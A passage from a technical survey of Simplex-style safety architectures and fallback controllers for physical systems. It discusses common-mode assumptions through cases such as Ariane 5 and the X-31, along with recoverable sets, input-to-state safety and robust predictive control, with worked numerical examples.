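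Ordinary Simplex fails if the operating system crashes and stops the backup controller. Abdi and colleagues reduce this dependence on the operating system by adding a hardware timer that restarts the whole computer if a critical task misses its expected finishing time. The computer then reloads its software from read-only memory. If it restarts fast enough for the backup to meet its next deadline, the interruption does not affect the plant's behavior. The backup's proof still depends on the same model of the plant, so a restart does not help if the plant no longer matches that model, for example because a brake has worn.

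### Backups for plants that physical failures have changed

*RSimplex* (Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, 2018) addresses the assumption that the plant stays the same. It notes that Simplex handles software faults efficiently, but that physical damage can invalidate its model and therefore the recoverable set. Methods for controlling damaged plants, in contrast, usually require fault-free control software. RSimplex is meant to handle both kinds of failure at once.

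Its model of the plant after the k-th physical failure is

ẋ = Ax + Bu + f_k(x, t).

A and B are known, and the unknown function f_k represents the effect of the damage. In one example, a cart balances a pendulum, and damage to the cart's wheels increases friction. The extra friction goes into f_k, and the rest of the model is unchanged.

RSimplex adds a monitor that estimates f_k while the plant runs. In effect, the monitor subtracts Ax + Bu from the plant's actual rate of change and smooths the result. Wang and colleagues prove that the monitor's output equals the smoothed value of f_k whatever inputs the advanced controller sends, so a software fault does not look like physical damage. The decision module switches to the backup if this estimate exceeds a threshold or if the state is about to leave the safety envelope, the set of states within which the backup can keep the plant.

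The backup also differs from the one in ordinary Simplex. One version uses L1 adaptive control, which quickly estimates the unknown term and cancels the slower part of it. The other uses the monitor's output for the same purpose. Either version keeps the plant within a fixed distance of a completely known ideal model, even after several failures in succession. The engineer computes the safety envelope from that model and allows for the distance.

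In return, the proof needs new assumptions. The engineer must know bounds on how strongly f_k can vary with the state and on its size at x = 0. Failures must be separated by a minimum time, and neither the sensors nor the actuators may fail. L1Simplex, an earlier version that Wang and colleagues presented in 2013, covered a narrower class of physical failures. RSimplex extends the method to nonlinear failures.

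In the scalar plant, a change from a = 1 to a = 2 adds the term f₁(x) = x. RSimplex can allow for it if the engineer anticipated a change of this size. But the state must already lie in the backup's invariant set when the switch happens. If the plant is at 0.8 when a doubles, the backup cannot recover it, even if a monitor detects the change within a tenth of a second. The advanced controller would therefore have to keep |x| below 0.5 even while a is still 1.

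RSimplex replaces the assumption that the plant is unchanged with the weaker assumption that any damage stays within the bounds. If the damage exceeds them, the guarantee no longer applies, and RSimplex does not specify what to do.

### Proving safety while the plant is running

Other variants change when the backup controller is verified. In ordinary Simplex, engineers verify it before the plant starts. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) criticize many papers for assuming this has been done, although the architecture guarantees nothing without it. Verification is hard for complicated plants and for many capable controllers, including neural networks.

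*Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement with a design called Black-Box Simplex. The backup proposes a sequence of future commands rather than a single one. The decision module uses the dynamics model to check whether the advanced controller's next command, followed by this sequence, would keep the plant safe. If so, the module stores the sequence and lets the advanced controller act; otherwise, it follows the last sequence that passed. Safety again follows by induction, since the system always holds a stored sequence that has passed the check. The backup is allowed to make mistakes because the check rejects unsafe proposals before the plant carries them out.

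The check relies on the model's prediction, so the method needs an accurate model of the plant, as the paper acknowledges. A wrong model can also be more harmful here than in ordinary Simplex, because a stored sequence does not respond to new measurements. Suppose the scalar plant is at x = 0.4 and the model has a = 1. The sequence "apply −1 for 0.51 seconds, then 0" takes the modelled plant exactly to zero, where it stays. If a is really 2, the plant is still at 0.22 when the correction ends, and it leaves the safe set about 1.1 seconds later. Applying −1 until the measured state reached zero would have worked, because 0.4 is below the limit of 0.5. In normal operation the backup reduces this problem by proposing a new sequence every period from the latest measurement, but the stored sequence is still used when new ones fail the check or arrive too late.

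Maderbacher and colleagues keep the verified backup but enlarge its known recoverable set during operation. When the advanced controller proposes a command that would take the plant outside this set, the backup takes over, and the system analyses the state the command would have led to. If the system proves that the backup could have recovered from that state, it adds the state to the set, along with those the backup would pass through while recovering, and the decision module will not interfere there again. If the proof fails, the system searches for a "patch", a short series of commands that leads back into the set.

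This reduces unnecessary interventions, which are common because safety proofs tend to underestimate what a backup can do. It also removes some of the margin that happened to protect against a wrong model. In the scalar example, the ellipsoid method certified |x| ≤ 0.83, although with a = 1 the same backup, running at its input limit, can recover from any |x| below 1. A run-time proof could extend the certified set to, for example, |x| ≤ 0.95. Full correction from x = 0.83 still works if a is actually 1.15, but from x = 0.95 it fails once a exceeds about 1.05.

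### Several backups on a delivery robot

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* describes a 2026 design that lets the decision module choose between backup controllers. The paper includes tests on a physical robot, which show how well a Simplex guarantee holds when the plant differs from its model.

The robot follows a path on a pavement, as a parcel-delivery robot would, and must stay within one metre of it. The engineers divided the path's possible curvatures into ranges. For each range and each backup, they computed in advance the positions and headings from which that backup would return the robot to the path without straying too far. During a run, the decision module estimates the curvature ahead and combines the sets for the relevant ranges. This allows more freedom than a single set that must work on every path. The choice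 between backups depends on the state and the path, and all the backups share one model of the robot. Supervisory control, by contrast, chooses between controllers according to which of several models fits the data.

The tests used two backup controllers. One drives the robot at 1 m/s and can recover from a wider range of states than the other, which drives it at 1.5 m/s. Recovery can begin with the slower controller and switch to the faster one as the robot gets closer to the path.

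The engineers first simulated the robot with the same equations they had used to compute the sets. In 4,000 runs they reversed the advanced controller's steering for three seconds, while the decision module looked ahead one control period (0.05 seconds). The largest deviation was 0.98 metres, so the robot stayed within its limit every time. Having both backups also let the robot deviate further before the switch, which came at 0.44 metres on average, compared with 0.41 for the slower backup alone and 0.39 for the faster one alone.

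These equations leave out several features of a real robot, including wheel slip. The engineers then tested in a more realistic simulator with wheel slip and sensor noise, and afterwards on the robot itself, again with deliberate steering faults. They also varied how far ahead the decision module looked. A longer look-ahead makes the module switch earlier. The table gives the largest deviations on circular paths.

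| Look-ahead | Realistic simulator | Physical robot | Violations on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 period (0.05 s) | 3.28 m | 11.44 m | 27 in 48 interventions |
| 5 periods (0.25 s) | 1.22 m | 2.31 m | 36 in 58 interventions |
| 10 periods (0.5 s) | 0.81 m | 1.11 m | 3 in 129 interventions |
| 15 periods (0.75 s) | 0.47 m | 0.68 m | 0 in 70 interventions |

The look-ahead that was enough when the robot's equations matched the model's let the physical robot stray more than eleven metres. No component had broken, and the backup controllers ran as designed. They failed because the physical robot differed from its model.

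Ten periods appeared sufficient even in the more realistic simulator, but the robot still broke the limit three times at that setting. All three violations happened with both backups enabled, and the paper attributes them to direct switches to the faster backup during a recovery. The second backup helped in the ideal simulation, where its recoverable set was accurate, but on the robot it added another set that could be wrong.

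A look-ahead of fifteen periods worked in every test on the circular tracks. The engineers found this figure by trial, so it is evidence about the robot and does not follow from the proof. Even if the 70 interventions were independent and similar to future ones, zero violations would be compatible with a true failure rate of about 4%. In three further runs along an urban test track, the advanced controller was a neural network trained to imitate a human operator, and the look-ahead was twelve periods. The backups intervened briefly about once per run, and the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of the path.

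The paper suggests adding wheel slip, actuator delay and acceleration limits to the model used for the advance computation, so that the proof itself would determine the safety margin. The larger model would cover the differences found in these trials. But a tyre that wore smooth after the computation could still slip more than the model allowed. The engineers would then need either a bound that covers worn tyres or a way to detect that the old bound had failed.

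## Assumptions shared by the primary controller and its fallback

The delivery robot's two backup controllers shared a model that left out wheel slip, so a slipping wheel could make both recoverable sets wrong at once. A common-mode assumption is one that both the primary controller and its fallback depend on. If it is false, neither controller's guarantee applies, however carefully the engineers verified each one.

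A shared component always introduces a common-mode assumption. If both controllers read the same speedometer, both depend on its accuracy. But two controllers with no parts in common can also share an assumption. Suppose each has its own speedometer, and both speedometers infer the car's speed from wheel rotation. If the wheels lock on ice, both will read zero while the car slides.

Two independent faults can also occur together. In a vehicle with two speedometers, one's cable might break on the same journey that the other's battery runs down. Because these failures have no common cause, the probability of both is the product of their separate probabilities. Duplicating equipment protects well against such coincidences, but not against a false assumption that both copies share.

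The table lists what a primary controller and its fallback commonly share. The example is a car whose primary controller assumes strong brakes (level 1) and whose fallback assumes weaker ones (level 2).

| What both depend on | How one false assumption defeats both |
|---|---|
| Sensors and state estimate | The distance sensor reads 20 m too long, so both controllers brake too late |
| Actuators | A brake hose bursts, and neither controller can slow the car |
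| Timing | An overloaded computer delays both controllers' commands |
| Specification of the safe set | The safe set measures the gap from the bumper, but the car is carrying a pole that sticks out in front |
| Data used to fit the models | All the recorded stops took place on dry roads, so both deceleration figures are too high for ice |
| The engineers' picture of the environment | Both models assume a flat road, and the car is on a steep descent |

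The level 2 brake assumption is common-mode, because the level 1 assumption cannot hold without it. The same is true of a fallback's assumption whenever the fallback only widens the primary controller's uncertainty set.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

On 4 June 1996 the European rocket Ariane 5 veered off course on its first flight, about 37 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine, and broke up. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the rocket's two inertial reference units, which measure its orientation and motion. One unit was active and the other was on standby to take over if the first failed. They had identical hardware and software.

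Both units were still running a function that aligns the sensors before launch and has no use after lift-off. The function calculated a number related to horizontal velocity and converted it to a 16-bit format, which cannot hold values above 32,767. When the number exceeded that limit, the conversion failed and the standby unit shut down, as its specification required. Less than a tenth of a second later, the active unit shut down for the same reason. It also sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

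The primary and backup units both relied on this number staying within range. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause such an error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including this one, because they believed that physical limits or a large safety margin would keep the values in range. That was true of this variable on Ariane 4, which already used the same software. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and the project partners had agreed to leave its trajectory out of the units' specification. The assumed range was in effect a crude dynamics model, because it depended on a limit to the rocket's horizontal velocity early in the flight.

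The shutdown rule depended on another shared assumption, that failures would be random hardware failures. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board explains that the programme's engineers designed for this kind of failure. When one unit fails at random, it makes sense to switch to the other, which is probably working. But a design error affects both units, and here the rule shut down two units with working hardware.

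The Board recommended switching off the alignment function at lift-off and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best available data. A standby unit built this way could have supported the more robust claim that it would keep supplying usable orientation data as long as its gyroscopes, accelerometers and navigation software worked, regardless of how horizontal velocity affected the alignment calculation. Nothing in the flight data contradicted the assumption that these components worked.

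### The loss of the X-31

The X-31 was an experimental US-German jet that could fly at very high angles of attack, with its nose pointing far above its direction of travel. Its flight computers used the measured airspeed to decide how far to move the control surfaces. On 19 January 1995, ice partly blocked the airspeed probe, and the reading fell well below the true airspeed. The computers therefore moved the surfaces too far, and the aircraft began to pitch violently. The pilot, Karl-Heinz Lang, ejected and survived with serious back injuries (Merlin, Bendrick and Holland, *Breaking the Mishap Chain*, NASA).

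The force on a control surface grows roughly with the square of the airspeed. If a controller fully compensates for this effect but receives an airspeed reading that is half the true value, it will move the surfaces about four times as far as it should.

The X-31 had two air data computers, but a single probe supplied both. The system could detect bad data only when the computers' outputs differed, and with ice in the probe both produced the same wrong figure. Levine reports in *X-31's loss* that the project's chief engineer described the air data as redundant electronically but not mechanically.

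The aircraft also had a fallback mode, R3, that did not need the probe. In R3, the computers used fixed settings that kept the aircraft stable over a wide range of conditions, including landing, and pilots had landed safely in this mode after earlier air data failures. R3 could have supported the claim that the aircraft stays controllable within that range whatever the probe reads, and the ice did not make that claim false.

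R3 did not depend on the probe, but the decision to switch to it did, because the pilot had to select R3 by pressing a button and the system would prompt him to do so only if the air data computers disagreed. In their safety analyses, the analysts relied on R3 to deal with a loss of airspeed data because they wrongly believed the system would detect any such loss.

In simulations before the X-31's first flight, the aircraft went out of control when the pressure readings failed. Merlin and colleagues explain that the engineers thought only a sudden event such as a bird strike could make the readings fail, and that the pilot would then have time to select the fallback mode, R3. They did not consider ice, because the rules kept the aircraft out of icing conditions and its original probe had a heater, but the team later replaced that probe with an unheated one.

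Lang had evidence that the airspeed reading was wrong. His display showed 207 knots at an angle of attack of 20 degrees, which was impossible at that power setting. He suspected ice but thought the heater was working. Seconds before he lost control, he learned that it might not be connected. A monitor that checked airspeed against power and angle of attack could have prompted him to select R3. It would not have required a second probe, but it would have needed its own model of how airspeed depends on the other two.

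A false assumption about when an independent warning would be needed also contributed to a fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in February 2005. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the incident. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, with the one judged healthier in charge. A fault in that computer stopped its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device measured the fuel and could warn that it was low, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both control computers had failed. Two engines stopped in flight, although other tanks held plenty of fuel.

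### What shared failures do to the arithmetic

Suppose the primary controller and its fallback each fail on one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion on which the system has to act to prevent an accident. If the failures are independent, both fail on one demand in a million. Reliability engineers allow for shared causes with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each channel's failures that also affect the other. (A channel is one of the alternative systems, here a controller.) With p = 0.001 and β = 0.1, the probability that both fail is

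βp + ((1 − β)p)² = 0.0001 + 0.0009² ≈ 0.0001008,

or about one in 10,000. As with the nested sets W1 and W2, the fallback fails about one time in ten when the primary controller has failed.

Improving each controller separately does little to lower the probability that both fail. Eliminating every unshared failure would lower it by less than 1%, while reducing β to 0.01 would lower it to about one in 90,000.

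Joint failures this rare are also hard to measure. To be 95% confident that two channels fail together less than once in a million demands, engineers would need about three million representative demands without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at the low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

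An average failure rate can mislead when an assumption shared by the primary and its fallback is false in a particular setting. The Ariane inertial reference units had worked on Ariane 4, but on the Ariane 5 trajectory they would have failed together every time.

### Does building the controllers differently help?

One way to reduce β is to build the two channels differently, an approach called diversity. In N-version programming, separate programmers each write a version of a program from the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

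Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked separately, and each version had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more cases and compared the outputs with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

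Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight versions failed at once.

The benefit of diversity depended heavily on which versions were paired. Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 tests. Version 20, from Irvine, failed on all of those tests too, so it would not have helped as a fallback for version 8. Version 24, also from Irvine, failed on 260 tests but never on the same test as version 8, so it would have been an ideal fallback on these tests.

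About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs, and some came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees. The specification was clear on both issues.

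Knight and Leveson caution that these were small programs for a single problem, and that a system with several versions can still be more reliable than one program. Language models have since made extra versions much cheaper to produce. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are now experimenting with many versions of a program from the same specification. If one language model writes them all, they may share its misunderstandings.

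Independently built channels can fail together even without a shared mistake, because some demands are harder than others. Suppose one demand in 100 is hard, and each channel fails on a tenth of the hard demands and on none of the easy ones. Each channel then fails on one demand in 1,000. If their failures on hard demands are independent, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of all demands, or one in 10,000. This is 100 times the one in a million that multiplying their overall failure rates would give.

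### Pairing a complex channel with a simple one

Littlewood and Rushby show that multiplying probabilities is legitimate when one system in a pair is simple enough that it may have no design faults. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, and nobody could plausibly claim that it has no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so engineers might reasonably claim that it has no design faults.

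Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a given demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, meaning that it would fail on at least one possible demand. The pair can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect B fails whenever A does. For known values of p_A and p_B, A's failure on a given demand is independent of whether B is perfect, because perfection is a property of B across all demands. The probability that both channels fail is therefore at most p_A × p_B.

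The argument has several conditions:

- Perfection means never violating the safety requirements that really matter. A proof that B matches its written specification is not enough if the specification is wrong.
- The two channels share very little equipment. Faulty sensors or switching logic could otherwise defeat both.
- The assessors' doubts about A and B are independent. If A fails in testing because its engineers misunderstood the requirements, the assessors may have to raise p_B too.

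To cover these remaining doubts, Littlewood and Rushby add a probability C that a common cause defeats both channels. With C = 0.00001, p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is

C + p_A p_B = 0.00001 + 0.00001 = 0.00002,

or one in 50,000. Half of this comes from C. If p_A and p_B both fell to 0.0001, their product would be only one in 100 million, but C would keep the total at about one in 100,000.

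A fallback that depends on a dynamics model cannot easily meet the standard of perfection. If its proof assumes that the car can decelerate at 2 m/s² or more, but the car will sometimes meet ice, the fallback will fail on some demands. It is then certain to be imperfect, so p_B is 1 and the bound is no better than for the primary controller alone. The fallback may still prevent most crashes, but this argument provides no way to quantify that benefit.

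### Different algorithms and sensors in Simplex designs

Recent Simplex designs diversify perception as well as control. In Perception Simplex, a learned driving system works alongside a simple geometric algorithm that finds obstacles with lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Synergistic Simplex* that the geometric algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if its height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With k = 0.02 and b = 0.2 m, for example, it detects any obstacle at least 1 m tall at 40 m. The car then limits its speed so that it can stop within the distance at which detection is certain.

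The learned system and its fallback share several assumptions, although the guarantee does not require a neural network to recognise the obstacle. In the tests, both relied on lidar, and the learned system also used cameras. The proof also assumes that no sensor fails, the brakes work and obstacles do not move.

Synergistic Simplex lets the safety layer use some of the learned system's outputs, which reduces unnecessary braking. Bansal and colleagues draw a graph of how faults can spread from one function to another. They prove that the safety layer must not use any output on which the learned obstacle detector also depends, because one error could then make both fail. It may use an output from a function with no path in the graph to or from the obstacle detector. They choose lane detection, which lets the safety layer brake less sharply for obstacles outside the car's lane.

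Synergistic Simplex preserves the guarantee when obstacle detection is the only function that fails. If lane detection fails too, the risk can be higher than under Perception Simplex. Suppose a lane-detection fault makes the car act unsafely with probability 0.2 and misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5, and an unchecked obstacle-detection fault makes the car act unsafely with probability 0.9. When both functions fail, the probability of an unsafe action is 0.2 under Perception Simplex, 0.56 under Synergistic Simplex and 0.92 with no safety layer.

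How often the primary controller and its fallback fail together depends on what they share. The definition of independence rules out a path between the two functions but allows a common source. In the tests, one neural network produced both the lane and obstacle outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so glare or an unfamiliar road could degrade both.

In ten simulated runs with an undetected obstacle in the car's lane, the learned system alone crashed every time, while both Simplex designs always stopped. With the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, no design crashed, but Perception Simplex finished only one of ten runs because it braked unnecessarily, while Synergistic Simplex finished seven. Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection throughout, so these runs did not test what happens when lane detection and obstacle detection fail together.

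## Larger uncertainty sets and smaller recoverable sets

If a fallback controller assumes a larger uncertainty set than the primary controller does, its assumptions are harder to refute, but it can guarantee safety from fewer states. When the primary model fails, the plant may already be in a state from which the fallback cannot guarantee safety.

### Why the recoverable sets are nested

Let R(W) be the largest recoverable set for an uncertainty set W. It contains every state from which some controller can keep the plant in the safe set forever, whatever disturbances in W occur. If W1 lies inside W2, then R(W2) lies inside R(W1):

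1. Take any state in R(W2). From there, some controller keeps the plant safe against every sequence of disturbances in W2.
2. Every sequence of disturbances in W1 is also a sequence of disturbances in W2.
3. The same controller therefore keeps the plant safe against every sequence in W1, so the state is in R(W1).

The recoverable set of the unstable plant from the Simplex example shrinks as the bound on disturbances grows. With a disturbance w of size at most m, the plant follows ẋ = ax + u + w, where |u| ≤ 1. At a positive x, full correction against the worst disturbance gives ẋ = ax − 1 + m, so a controller can hold the plant only where |x| ≤ (1 − m)/a. With a = 1, raising m from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers this limit from 0.9 to 0.5. If m is above 1, no state is recoverable.

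For the braking car, the recoverable set is v² ≤ 2ad. With an obstacle 60 m ahead, the highest recoverable speed is √(2 × 6 × 60) = 26.8 m/s at level 1, which assumes a deceleration of at least 6 m/s². At level 2, which assumes at least 2 m/s², it is √(2 × 2 × 60) = 15.5 m/s. A car travelling at 20 m/s is therefore inside the recoverable set at level 1 but outside it at level 2. At level 2 the car is no longer guaranteed to stop in time, but it still will if its brakes deliver at least 3.4 m/s².

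A weaker assumption level helps only if the state is already in that level's recoverable set when the stronger level fails, and is still there when the fallback starts. Under level 2's assumptions, the car needs 56.25 m to stop from 15 m/s. If it keeps cruising while a monitor gathers evidence of weak brakes, it leaves the recoverable set after a quarter of a second.

Some methods that adjust W during operation assume that this problem does not arise. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) presents a method that enlarges or reduces the disturbance bound according to recent prediction errors. Its safety result assumes that a safe input exists for every bound the method produces. For the car at 20 m/s, that assumption fails once the bound grows to cover level 2.

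### The price of respecting the weaker level

The primary controller can keep the fallback available by staying inside R(W2). A car that can always see 60 m of clear road would then have to drive at 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) instead of 26.8 m/s (97 km/h), and a 10 km journey would take nearly 11 minutes instead of just over six.

Respecting W2 slows the car on every journey. In the earlier example of 10,000 journeys, the lower speed protects the car on the 90 where W1 failed and W2 held, and many of those 90 may not include an emergency stop.

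A car that always stays in R(W2) also no longer depends on W1 for its safety. Level 2 becomes its primary guarantee, and only level 3 remains as a fallback. The stronger model can still help the car drive smoothly, but the problem of what to do if the assumed model fails now applies to level 2.

### Fisac and colleagues' safety function

The ordering above compares disturbance bounds that hold at every state. The safe policy that Fisac and colleagues use can work even if the bound is wrong at some states. The proof of this depends on how they measure safety.

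They start with a margin l(x), which is negative when the state x violates a constraint and zero or positive otherwise. For the car, the margin can be the gap to the obstacle. They then treat safety as a game in which the controller maximizes the smallest margin reached over time and the disturbance, which can take any value within its bound, minimizes it. The safety function V(x) is that smallest margin when the plant starts at x and both sides play optimally. The largest recoverable set is therefore the set of states with V(x) ≥ 0.

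For the braking car,

V = d − v²/(2a),

which is the gap left after the car has stopped with the weakest braking that the bound allows. At 20 m/s and 60 m, V is about 27 m at level 1 and −40 m at level 2. Most plants have no such formula, so Fisac and colleagues compute V numerically on a grid of states. The computation grows quickly with the number of state variables, and their examples have only two.

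For any α ≥ 0, the states with V(x) ≥ α form a robust invariant set. If the controller follows the optimal safe policy from a state with V(x) = α, the smallest margin over the whole future is at least α. The smallest margin over the remaining future is then also at least α at every later point, so V never falls below α along the path.

The plant's state changes continuously, so it can leave this set only by crossing the contour V(x) = α. The safe policy keeps the state inside forever if the actual disturbance lies within the bound everywhere on that contour, even if the bound is wrong everywhere else.

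Suppose the last 9 m before the obstacle are icy and allow a deceleration of only 1 m/s², while the level 1 bound is correct on the rest of the road. The car is at least 10 m from the obstacle everywhere on the contour V = 10 m, so the bound is correct there. A car at 20 m/s that starts braking on this contour, 43 m from the obstacle, stops before it reaches the ice. If it starts braking only at V = 0, 33 m from the obstacle, it reaches the ice at about 10.4 m/s and hits the obstacle at about 9.5 m/s.

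In this example we know where the ice is. Without information about where its bound is wrong, a controller cannot determine which contour to enforce, or whether any contour would work.

### Checking the disturbance bound during flight

Fisac and colleagues use a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions, to estimate where the bound is reliable. The robot measures the disturbance by subtracting the model's predicted acceleration from the observed acceleration. The engineer specifies how closely disturbances at neighbouring states resemble each other, so each measurement also updates the disturbance estimate at nearby states.

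At each state, the Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation for the disturbance. If the engineer wants the bound to contain the disturbance with probability p = 0.95, the bound is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. Computing V from a new bound can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the learning algorithm stays in control only while V(x) > 0 and λ(x) exceeds a threshold, where λ(x) is the updated probability that the old bound is correct at the current state.

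Suppose the old estimate at some state had mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 m/s², which gives a bound of ±0.98 m/s². New measurements nearby move the mean to 0.7 m/s² but don't change the standard deviation. The probability that the disturbance lies within the old bound falls from 0.95 to about 0.71. If the threshold is 0.8, the safe policy takes over even when V(x) is well above zero. It chooses the input with the greatest worst-case increase in V, which moves the robot towards states where more contours of V lie between it and danger.

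This local test guarantees only that, with probability at least λ(x), V will not fall in the next moment. The global test, which checks a whole contour, is harder to compute because standard numerical methods can handle only about 25 sample states at a time.

The two tests can differ greatly. If the states were independent, a bound that is correct with probability 0.95 at each of 25 states would be correct at all of them with probability of about 0.28. Correlation between neighbouring states raises this probability, but the engineer chose the form of that correlation.

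The method intervenes earlier in exchange for several further assumptions:

- The Gaussian process describes the disturbance well. The robot fits the strength and range of the correlations to data, and keeps them fixed between updates of the bound.
- The robot observes its full state and can measure its acceleration approximately, with normally distributed errors.
- The disturbance depends only on the state and varies at a limited rate from one state to another.

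The last assumption excludes changes over time. Fisac and colleagues suggest adding time as a variable when conditions change slowly, so that older measurements are given less weight. A sudden change is still difficult to handle, because measurements from before it still count as evidence about the same states.

### The quadrotor experiments

Fisac and colleagues flew quadrotors between a floor and a ceiling 2.8 m above it. Their model included only gravity, thrust and an unknown disturbance to the vertical acceleration.

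In one test, the learned controller began with all its settings at zero, so the quadrotor went into free fall. The safe policy, computed for disturbances of up to 1.5 m/s² in either direction, applied full thrust and stopped it just above the floor. At first the safe policy had to intervene repeatedly, which slowed the learning. After about 40 seconds the learned controller managed to climb, and after a minute it was roughly following a target height that alternated between 1.5 m and 0.1 m. The quadrotor never crashed. This test did not use the Gaussian process, so it relied entirely on the fixed disturbance bound.

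Another experiment started with the same bound but let the quadrotor replace it. After ten seconds, the quadrotor computed a new bound from its first few measurements. This bound was too narrow, which made the recoverable set too large. The measured disturbances soon approached the edge of the bound, and the local test compensated for the error by keeping the quadrotor away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the quadrotor computed a wider bound and a recoverable set between the first two in size, and went back to following its target.

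The fan test described earlier used a lighter quadrotor and a bound of ±2 m/s², which more than covered the model's error in still air. The quadrotor repeatedly hit the ground without the check but stayed clear of the disturbed air with it.

The fan broke the assumption that the disturbance depends only on the state, and the quadrotor was using the local test, which does not guarantee lasting safety. The quadrotor's success is therefore evidence that the method can work even when its proof does not apply. The quadrotor could retreat to undisturbed air higher up. If the fan had affected the whole room, moving away from the floor would not have brought the disturbance back within the bound.

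### How far the state can leave the set

Input-to-state safety is a way to say what happens when a disturbance pushes the plant out of the set that a controller was meant to keep it in. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (2018) defines a larger set for each disturbance size and proves that the plant stays in it. If the original set is h(x) ≥ 0, the larger one is

h(x) ≥ −γ(δ),

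where δ is the largest size of the disturbance and γ is a function that starts at zero and increases. (*Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) prefers the name "disturbance-to-state safety", because the "input" here is the disturbance and not the controller's command.)

Imagine a robot approaching a line painted one metre in front of a wall. Let x be its distance from the line. The controller limits the approach speed to 0.5x metres per second and backs away at the same rate if the robot crosses the line. With no disturbance, the robot never crosses. If something pushes it towards the wall at up to δ metres per second, then

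ẋ ≥ −0.5x − δ,

and the robot can cross the line by at most 2δ metres, where its retreat cancels the push. A push of 0.1 m/s can take it 0.2 m over the line, and a push of 0.4 m/s can take it 0.8 m over. Above 0.5 m/s it may hit the wall. The result protects the robot only because someone painted the line a metre early.

A controller can reduce the crossing by correcting harder wherever its input has a strong effect on h. Let g be the strength of that effect. If the disturbance acts through the same channel as the input, a suitable controller ensures that

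dh/dt ≥ −αh + g²/ε − gδ ≥ −αh − εδ²/4,

where the second inequality comes from completing the square. The state then satisfies h ≥ −εδ²/(4α). *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) derives this limit for a pendulum balanced upright, and adjusts ε to control how far the set grows. A smaller ε gives a tighter set but demands larger corrections.

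These results usually measure the whole disturbance, but after an invalidation the engineer is more interested in how far the disturbance exceeds the bound. *Persistently Feasible Robust Safe Control by Safety Index Synthesis* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2022) considers a controller that is already robust to a known uncertainty set, and adds an unmodelled error of size at most M to the plant's rate of change. If the controller drives any violation back towards zero at a rate α times its size, the violation never exceeds kM/α, where k limits how quickly the safety measure changes with the state. For the robot, k = 1 and α = 0.5, so the violation is at most 2M.

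Such claims still hold after the original bound fails, but only as statements about how the violation depends on M. An observation that invalidates the bound does not set an upper limit on M.

They also require an actuator with spare capacity. A car that is already braking fully cannot brake any harder. If it starts braking at the edge of the level 1 set and its true deceleration is b instead of 6, it overshoots by (v²/2)(1/b − 1/6) metres. At 20 m/s this is about 7 m for b = 5, 33 m for b = 3 and 167 m for b = 1, and the overshoot grows without limit as b approaches zero. *Input-to-State Safe Backstepping* (2026) allows for such plants by defining γ only for disturbances below some maximum size.

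### Predictive controllers that keep a fallback available

Model predictive control (MPC) uses a model to plan inputs over a limited period, applies the first part of the plan, and plans again from the new state. The planner can require that a fallback remain possible, which restricts the primary controller to the fallback's recoverable set.

In *A Robust Model Predictive Control Algorithm with a Reactive Safety Mode*, Carson, Açıkmeşe and colleagues designed such a controller for vehicles whose path may suddenly be blocked or that may be closer to the ground than expected. In the standard mode, feedback keeps the vehicle's actual state within a fixed tube around the planned path. If activated, the safety mode holds the vehicle near a reference state, such as standing still at its current position.

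The planner keeps the whole planned path close enough to such reference states that the safety mode is available at any moment. The proof adds the maximum distance between the actual state and the plan, which the tube limits, to the maximum distance between the plan and the reference, which the planner limits. Together these limits keep the vehicle in the set where the safety mode can hold it. Earlier designs cited by Carson and colleagues guaranteed safety only at the end of the planning period, and assumed that the constraints would not change before then.

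The safety mode again restricts speed and space. In the simulated example, the planned position could range from −0.3 to 4.95 without the safety mode, but only from −0.15 to 4.8 with it. The planned motion also had to be able to stop within 0.15 of any point with an acceleration of about 1.2, which is impossible from a speed above about 0.6. Without the safety mode, the speed limit was 0.9.

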